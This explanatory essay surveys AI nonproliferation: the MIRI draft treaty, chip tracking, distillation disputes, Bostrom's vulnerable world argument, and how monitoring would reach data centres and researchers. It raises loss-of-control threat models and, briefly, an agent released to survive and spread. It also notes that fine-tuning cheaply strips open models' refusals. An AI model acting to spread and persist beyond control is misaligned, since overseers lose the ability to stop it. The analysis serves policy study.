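# AI nonproliferation and the risks of surveillance, international overreach and centralised control

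## What AI nonproliferation is and what people fear from it

AI nonproliferation is the attempt to stop or slow the spread of dangerous artificial intelligence to more states, companies and people. The name and many of the proposals come from nuclear policy. A nonproliferation regime has rules about who may build or hold the most capable systems, monitoring to check compliance, and enforcement against those who break the rules. Supporters want to prevent misuse, where people could use AI to do serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where AI systems could act against human intentions in ways that nobody can stop. Critics and many supporters fear that the regime itself will put ordinary people under surveillance, that international bodies or the states behind them will exceed their mandate, and that a few actors will end up deciding who may use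 the technology.

A proposed treaty, which no government has signed, shows how closely the protection AI nonproliferation offers is linked to the fears about it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They want to halt all work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely.

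Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through huge amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until the responses improve. Specialists call the processing this takes compute and count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The MIRI draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a low limit, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much for its V3 model. A developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to open all its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. Inspectors from the United States and China, on site at the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse.

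The ban means little without inspectors, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look from outside much like one that answers customers' questions. But the inspection system lets officials of two governments block any sizeable training run in any member country and check the code behind it, and the treaty's technical staff can ask for a copy of the finished model. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could use these powers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present race is worse in this respect, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

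The draft also depends on knowing where the hardware is, so governments would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and serial numbers where available, and renew the register every 90 days. An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing equipment that performs like one H100, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need around a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would take almost two years, so the draft exempts smaller collections.

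### Chips, weights and know-how

Dangerous capability can reach a new actor as chips, as weights or as know-how. Governments have a very different grip on each.

Chips are physical, expensive and countable, but controlling them already involves checking on the people who use them. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026), the United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same kind of chip in data centres abroad, a loophole that many US lawmakers complain about. The Commerce Department moved against it in November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant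 computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Terms in the Federal Register from January 2026 also required buyers of chips licensed for China to screen their own remote users.

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, is one whose weights anyone can download as a file. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that very little can prevent a model's spread once its developer has released it openly, and that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can cheaply remove its built-in refusals. Users can also run such a model without a cloud company. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, conclude that when a capable model runs on a user's own machine, outsiders can no longer detect its use for weapons work or enforce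 any safeguard on it. The MIRI draft reflects this difficulty. It does not recall the 50 to 100 models, many of them open-weight, that had already passed its ceiling by mid-2025, and only forbids training them further beyond 10^23 FLOP.

Know-how, the most loosely defined of the three, includes published research and engineers' experience, but the current dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This did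 not require moving chips or weight files across a border. Distillation cannot copy everything the teacher can do, however, and the student still needs compute.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six drew billions of tokens (fragments of text) from the models over millions of exchanges, often through grey-market proxies that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, but they object to the scale, the disguise and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. According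 to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry answered that distillation is a common and neutral technique that US firms also use, some of them on Chinese models.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and both sides have a stake in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The agencies also list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released only in August and September 2025. Still, it is hard to doubt that the practice is widespread, because Chinese researchers describe it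 in their own papers. Companies can guard against it only by monitoring their users. The agencies advise them to look for suspicious accounts and prompts, alter the answers that suspects receive, and share what they learn with one another.

### The nuclear model and its limits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties, rests on a bargain. States with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them or help others make them, and to negotiate towards disarmament. States without them promise not to acquire any. In return, every party may share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The bargain has mostly held, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it.

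The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their commitments, and it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Physical constraints help its inspectors, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes industrial plant that is hard to hide or move. A power station can run without bomb-grade material, which also helps inspectors tell civil work from military work.

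Heads of AI companies have often named the IAEA as a model for governing their industry. Horowitz and Kahn argue against this in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so restricting it restricts ordinary business, which limits on warheads do not. Its strategic value depends on how good the model is, whereas even one old atomic bomb changes a state's position in the world. On this view, export controls give a temporary advantage, and the debate should be about how to use it.

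The opposing argument is that AI is easier to control than uranium, judged by its supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have one to three. But Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and says the proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need.

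The two positions are closer than they look because they concern different stages of a model's life. Training a very large model requires thousands of scarce chips in a building that inspectors can visit, so the nuclear comparison is fair at that stage. It fails once the weights are out. Horowitz and Kahn also allow a possible exception for superintelligence, which might give its owner a lasting lead if anyone built it. AI, like nuclear weapons, would then divide the world into those who have it and those who do not. They regard that prospect as unproven, but the MIRI draft's argument depends on taking it seriously.

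### Three separate fears

An AI nonproliferation regime can bring some of surveillance, international overreach and centralised control without the others. The three are often mentioned together, as though any regime strong enough to be effective must bring them all.

Tracking and restricting chips could centralise control over AI with very little surveillance of people. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* explains that location checks are now a leading proposal against smuggling. A bill before the US Congress would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of revealing diversion. The options include periodic on-site audits, according to the text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. None of these measures requires anybody to read private messages, and Belfield discusses audits in which the auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use. Yet Belfield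 would also let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. That agency would then have a large say in who may build advanced AI at all.

A government worried about home-made weapons could order AI companies to pass their customers' conversations to the police, and could also let officers search private computers for downloaded models. Surveillance would be heavy, but there would be no treaty or foreign inspectors, and hundreds of companies could remain free to build what they liked.

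International overreach occurs when an international body, or a state acting in its name, goes beyond what the members agreed or what the purpose justifies. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the compute ceilings immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approved it. If the two countries used that power to hold back a third country's industry, they would be overreaching, even without surveillance of any citizen. The draft also forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the building, which guards against a smaller abuse.

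A safeguard against one of these fears may therefore do nothing about another. An audit that hides the content of computations protects users' privacy, but it doesn't reduce the power of the body that keeps the register. Leaving enforcement to national governments avoids foreign inspections, but people are still policed by their own government.

### Misuse and loss of control

The dangers that motivate restriction need the same care, because a regime that suits one of them can miss the other.

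The risk of misuse depends on who has access to a capability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous in the hands of anyone who wants to make one, even after better models exist. Limiting access to a few careful companies would help, so it makes sense to keep the weights secret, screen customers and keep chips from hostile states. But these restrictions must last as long as the capability is dangerous, and they must cover more people as it becomes cheaper.

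Even developers with good intentions could lose control of an AI system. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive a catastrophe caused by the misuse of AI tools, and they reserve the word "irreversible" for systems that could permanently disempower people. If they are right, a well-meaning laboratory is as dangerous as a hostile one, and export controls on China accomplish little while American companies continue their work. The halt has to bind whoever is ahead, so the draft starts with the United States and China. It also has to cover research, since better methods would let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. At the outset, there are fairly few places and people to watch: large data centres, and the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers able to contribute to such work.

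The difference is clearest in the treatment of existing models. The MIRI draft would let people keep using the open-weight models they already have, because its drafters see no feasible way to stop them once the weights are public. That gap is tolerable in a plan to prevent superintelligence, which mainly has to stop the training of new and stronger models. It would be much harder to accept for someone worried chiefly about terrorists using AI to help make biological weapons.

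## The argument from catastrophic risk to surveillance and global authority

The best-known argument for close surveillance and an authority that can overrule states concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

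Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, states the hypothesis roughly as follows: if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and they have no reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems among themselves. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity (more than 1.1 billion people in 2019) or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

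### From a dangerous discovery to preventive policing

The argument starts from the possibility that some discovery will let small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom supports it by arguing that humanity was lucky with the atomic bomb. The material for a bomb is very hard to make, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, any science student could eventually have destroyed a city. A weapon that was harder to make could still end civilisation if a single use did enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

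The next premise is that threats of punishment will not deter everyone. Bostrom calls the undeterred the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or at least 7,700 people in 2019. If each could destroy a city, then hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity would be motive enough, even without a wish to end the world.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of dangerous people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. A technology that lets an average person kill a million people might about as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million or everyone. Halving the number of dangerous people would save the world only in cases where there were barely enough of them to destroy it. If each tenfold step in destructiveness is equally likely, the risk falls by about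 8 per cent, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step and nearly four such steps separate a million deaths from the whole of humanity.

Governments could try to suppress the dangerous knowledge instead. Bostrom imagines Szilard trying to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but he must tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes physics departments, some of the students it has shut out will guess the reason. Scientists abroad will discover the secret independently. Restricting materials works well where they are rare, but a government cannot confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom also rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he favours avoiding particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers.

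That leaves two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even against their immediate interests. The kind of vulnerability determines which remedy the world would need.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What would stabilise the world |
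|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | A few people whom nobody can deter gain the means of mass destruction | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance if some states refuse to provide it |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | States or other powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Global governance |
| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global governance to make every state regulate, with intensive surveillance only in special cases |
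| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | Well-coordinated people with good intentions use a technology that has a hidden flaw | Neither remedy directly, though more caution could help |

Surveillance of ordinary people is central only in the first row. Polluters can pay afterwards, and it hardly matters if a few escape. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance could worsen conflicts between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

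Both remedies are needed in the case of a pathogen that one malicious person could use to kill billions. Even one country without the means to monitor its citizens would then endanger all the others. Bostrom applies this even to a well-run state that refuses to monitor them because its constitution protects privacy, and he calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community". He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

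### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom invents the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

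Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could live under this system for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would be roughly $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of that year's world GDP of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The claim holds at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, because world output by that measure was more than $130 trillion and the share is about 0.8 per cent. Bostrom does not specify a measure, and little in his argument depends on it. The $140 is a bigger uncertainty, because he supposes this price and does not break it down. It would have to pay for the device, the data, the computing and round-the-clock staff, at 38 cents a day. He expects that the system would plausibly pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime.

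Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building such a system could leave too little time, because the system would take years to build and the warning could be as short as hours or days. For example, someone might read a newly published laboratory result and post a way for anybody to turn it into a weapon. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if nobody intends to turn the key. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic.

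Bostrom's claim is more limited than a recommendation to adopt these measures. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, better policing and global governance would protect against a wide range of disasters. That is a reason to want them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. His opening summary for policymakers can still be read as a recommendation, because it says that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require worldwide surveillance in real time.

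He also gives opposing reasons. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, people who felt permanently on the record might become timid and conventional, and a world government would be a single point of failure. He says he does not weigh these against the benefits.

The rule of proportion also assumes that surveillance would work and that the people running it would use it to prevent catastrophe. A 10 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable counts in favour of surveillance only to the extent that both are true. Bostrom says that whether surveillance would work depends on details such as how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from innocent work. He leaves the question of how it would be used for further study.

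### The same argument applied to AI

In the AI debate, the argument from misuse usually leads to controls on technology before it leads to controls on people. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reconstructs it in five steps:

1. AI is becoming much more capable, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point these abilities could make it much easier for bad actors to do massive harm, for example by hacking critical infrastructure or releasing new bioweapons.
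3. The world contains enough bad actors that some will try.
4. Society cannot reliably prevent such attacks at present, and even one could kill thousands or millions of people.
5. The only way to manage the risk is strict nonproliferation, which keeps these models from spreading widely.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks the first four steps are basically right. She rejects the fifth because she expects a regime strict enough to satisfy it would fail and would damage freedom. She would rather use a limited delay to strengthen society's defences.

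The first four steps closely follow Bostrom's premises, but the fifth departs from him. Nonproliferation means restricting information and materials, which he thinks can work against some threats but not in general. Supporters of AI nonproliferation are therefore assuming that it can work for AI because the ingredients are hard to obtain, like enriched uranium, rather than widely available, like glass. Freedom tags would then be unnecessary. But if that assumption is wrong and supporters still accept the first four steps, Bostrom's argument gives them a reason to favour policing people.

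Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang openly make that bet in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and their plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small "rogue" states has three parts.

Compute security means knowing where the high-end chips are and stopping smuggling. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also measure signal delays to establish their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch themselves off in a country where they weren't authorised.

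Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Here Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about publication, which is irreversible, and they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They do not propose trying to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services, because they think the attempt would take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

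The third pillar, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security and Toner calls "safeguards", covers the models that companies offer to the public. Developers train models to refuse help with weapons, and they filter questions and answers. They also check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need can get more help than an anonymous stranger. Governments would test these protections, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their system to cause great harm.

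This plan involves monitoring people, though it doesn't require anyone to wear a camera. The second pillar includes deeper background checks on employees and shared warnings about dismissed staff who seem to pose a security risk. The third requires companies to know who their users are and to detect attempts to get around the rules. Both are far narrower than the Panopticon because they apply to people who work on advanced models or ask for sensitive help.

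Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI would help attackers more than it protects society in biology and critical infrastructure, because both fields favour the attacker. A pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Power and water systems often run old software that operators cannot easily update or switch off, so known flaws can remain unfixed for years. Where a technology favours defence, they would spread it widely. Their case for restriction therefore depends on these judgements about particular fields, and they concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend.

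### How loss of control changes the argument

If the fear is loss of control, the system is dangerous no matter who builds it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. Suppose one system could do first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and a company ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that anyone who started this process at full speed with present methods would very probably lose control of it.

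Even well-meaning developers might launch a dangerous AI for fear of a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent to avoid falling behind. Bostrom writes in an endnote that a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He classes this with "safe first strike", so his analysis implies that the remedy is coordination between powerful actors and that surveillance of the general public would help little.

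This argument for global authority does not depend on terrorists, and it leaves open what form the authority should take. The MIRI draft agreement proposes a treaty with inspectors, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties without a threat of force would fail. They expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They use their three pillars mainly for the separate problem of terrorists and rogue states, although they also want close monitoring of AI that does research. Toner also separates the two problems and says her objections to nonproliferation do not apply to the risk of AI takeover.

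The separation is incomplete, however. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a single person could deliberately release a capable AI agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. If that became possible on ordinary hardware, loss of control would become a case of "easy nukes", and the argument for policing individuals would apply again.

### How many people want mass destruction?

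Very few people want to kill everyone. The candidates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) include apocalyptic terrorists who believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, ecoterrorists who want to rescue the biosphere from humanity, people like school shooters who want to kill as many as possible before dying, and some negative utilitarians, who believe that reducing suffering matters most. Most ordinary terrorists are not candidates. The essay *Who shapes global risk* describes a test that the scholar Torres proposed in 2018, which is whether a person would press a button that instantly killed all humans. A rebel fighting to free a country would not press it, because its people would die too.

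This shrinks the pool of people who would use a weapon that kills everybody, but it does much less to shrink the pool who would destroy a single city. Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million refers to the second group, and he calls it plausible without citing any count. His better evidence is that Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The number of willing people hardly matters for the most extreme weapons, since one determined group would be enough.

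In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Robin Hanson asks for a different kind of evidence. Many people in technology believe that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and other means, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who says the world is already growing more vulnerable, though Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom does not say so in the paper. A black ball could also arrive without a trend, just as records of deaths from conventional bombs up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima.

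The remedy may also affect the size of the apocalyptic residual. Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that totalitarian rule and ideology produce a significant share of the people in it. The effect is named after a Chinese scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković warns that if surveillance brings creeping totalitarianism, it could radicalise more people and so increase the danger that justified it. The mechanism is believable, but Ćirković illustrates it with fiction and gives no estimate of its size. Such people also emerge without totalitarian rule, as Aum Shinrikyo did in democratic Japan. Even doubling the residual would add only modestly to the risk unless the numbers began very low, by the same calculation Bostrom applies to halving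 it.

### Are states the larger danger?

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, through wars, massacres and famines. A critic can therefore say that the Panopticon would strengthen the most dangerous actors in order to restrain less dangerous ones. Bostrom himself gives critics some material in another endnote, where he imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to stay in power. Today revolt and economic collapse would usually stop them, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints.

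Bostrom's defenders can give two answers. The first is that individuals have killed few people in the past partly because they lacked the technology to kill more, and the hypothesis is about what happens once they have it. The second is that Bostrom does not call for surveillance regardless of the threat. Ćirković, although worried about totalitarianism, defends him on this point, writing that the measures Bostrom discusses raise the danger of tyranny only in proportion to the threat they address. In an unlucky enough world, something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

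Both answers are sound, but they defend the hypothesis better than they defend any actual programme. A government deciding whether to build the system would not know which world it was in. It would also have to trust its successors to keep the response in proportion, and on that point Bostrom says only that good design might make the system "somewhat resistant" to misuse.

### Can anyone recognise a black ball in advance?

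If people could tell in advance which discoveries would be catastrophic, they could restrict work on those few and leave everyone else alone. Ćirković thinks such prediction deserves much more effort. Technologies build on one another in steps that engineers can explain, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which others and mark the dangerous branches. A good mechanic understands a car in a similar way, without knowing every part in detail. Ćirković admits that a complete map is far off, and offers the mapping as an addition to Bostrom's remedies.

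Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives reasons for doubt. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry. Then anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface on fire, because burning magnesium breaks down carbon dioxide and releases more oxygen. Scientific progress would have removed their main protection. Nielsen does not conclude that Earth is like this. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such discoveries are extremely unlikely, and sees a range of positions in between.

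Ignorance of this kind weakens both targeted rules and general surveillance, though it seems to favour surveillance. The Panopticon's officers, like the people who write targeted rules, must know what they are looking for. On Nielsen's planet, a person carrying oxygen and a spark would have looked harmless before anyone understood fire.

AI is somewhat easier to assess, because developers can test a model before they release it. Toner cites trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon, and OpenAI's warning about its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such tests can show that a particular danger is close, but they are less useful for dangers nobody has thought to test for. A later improvement in technique may also give an old model abilities it did not show in testing.

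A last objection is that vaccines, protective equipment or better immunity could deal with an engineered pathogen, making surveillance unnecessary. Bostrom's defenders can reply that he has already allowed for this. In his terms, a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, so a pathogen that cheap vaccines could stop would not be a black ball. The reply is correct, but only by definition, and it doesn't establish whether AI-assisted bioweapons are black balls. That depends on how fast defences improve and how widely the capability spreads in the meantime.

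## Monitoring chips and monitoring people

Surveillance means the systematic observation of people, including their work, their communications and their use of computers. An inspector who counts chips in a warehouse observes equipment, while an official who reads a researcher's email observes a person. Governments would call both activities monitoring, but the opportunities for abuse are very different. From least to most intrusive, the main possibilities are:

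| What officials monitor | What they learn | Whom it affects | What abuse becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and location | How many chips exist, who bought them and where they are | A handful of manufacturers, and their customers | Denying equipment to a rival company or country |
| Data centres | Size, ownership and power use | Owners and staff, plus dealers and technicians when the site is small | Closing or seizing a site, or spying on other work there |
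| Type of computation | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Operators and their business customers | Switching off lawful work |
| Training code and data | A developer's methods, and any personal records in the data | Developers of medium-sized models, and people whose details are in the data | Stealing trade secrets or blocking a competitor |
| What users ask a model | Questions, plans and worries | Hundreds of millions of people | Searching for dissent, or blackmail |
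| Researchers' devices and communications | Unpublished ideas, contacts and much of a person's private life | Thousands to tens of millions, depending on who counts as a researcher | Intimidating critics and suppressing legitimate research |
| The general population | Movements, contacts and opinions | Everyone | Political repression of a whole society |

How much monitoring reveals about each person is separate from how many people it covers. Police who search a hundred researchers' laptops learn a lot about a few people, while a company that screens prompts may learn only a little about each of its hundreds of millions of users. The MIRI draft agreement covers chips, data centres, computation, training code and researchers, but it does not require anyone to screen users' prompts or watch the general population.

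### Counting chips

The draft treaty would require monitoring of each AI chip from the factory, through sale and transport, to a registered data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because production is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within one country, and wait for the treaty's technical staff to approve the move. These records reveal little about people's private lives, but whoever controls the approvals can prevent a company from getting the equipment it needs.

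*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm a chip's location. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could instead use signal delays to prove roughly where they are, as Hendrycks and colleagues also propose. Visits could begin immediately but would give foreigners access to the building. Remote checks might reveal no more than a chip's general location, but they would probably need chips that are harder to tamper with than today's.

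Undeclared chips are harder to find, and searching for them soon involves investigating people. One H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs power lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters, they would rely more on watching the black market and on sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers. They would also interview the technicians and hardware vendors who help set up data centres. Finding the last few thousand chips would therefore require informants, even if the regime's only aim was to count chips.

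The draft forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Owners would keep their property, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. This limit supports the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training, because 16 H100s would need almost two years to reach it, while a data centre with 100,000 could do so in less than three hours. Approval and monitoring begin at a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues set high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They describe all these numbers as guesses that need further study.

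### Looking inside the data centre

A registered data centre may run existing models for customers (inference), but it may not train a large new one. The draft would let inspectors stay on site, install cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic so that they can tell the two apart.

Scher and Thiergart find one method especially promising because it requires no access to code. Inspectors could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data during training as they adjust the model's weights, but they need to send far less to answer a question in text. The group could still send answers to customers, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. The inspectors would not learn what any customer had typed.

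Even this light form of monitoring gives officials power over the computers. The draft permits remote deactivation and requires chips to be off whenever the technical staff cannot verify what the chips are doing. An official could stop lawful work without seeing any of it, by saying that the checks were inconclusive.

Measurements from outside, such as power use, may also be too weak. Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could reliably expose a government that was trying to disguise its training. Stronger checks reveal more about the computations themselves. For example, an operator could declare every computation, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the declarations were true.

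The draft's review of code and data for training runs between the two thresholds is even more intrusive. Scher and colleagues recognise that the data may include health records, bank details, trade secrets and classified material, so they would log access and guard against copying. Inspectors would also check the code against a list of approved AI techniques. A company with a new method would have to disclose it to American and Chinese officials before using it at this scale, although engineers are working on ways to make such checks without exposing secrets.

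### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on computing would gradually lose their effect if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A single invention can cut it further, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it reduced the requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone could monitor them all, and they call the idea "certainly not morally desirable".

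The draft would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. People could still work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical staff would divide restricted research into a controlled category, which could continue under monitoring, and a prohibited one. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research.

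Restricting AI research shifts monitoring from chips to people, because a new algorithm often takes very little hardware to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, so some need large experiments, which inspectors have a better chance of detecting. Before that stage, the evidence is mostly in what researchers write, whom they work for and what they tell each other.

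Each country would therefore need an agency that knows the researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in selected organisations. The interviews and employment checks could extend to people who worked on these subjects legally before the ban, even if they have since changed careers.

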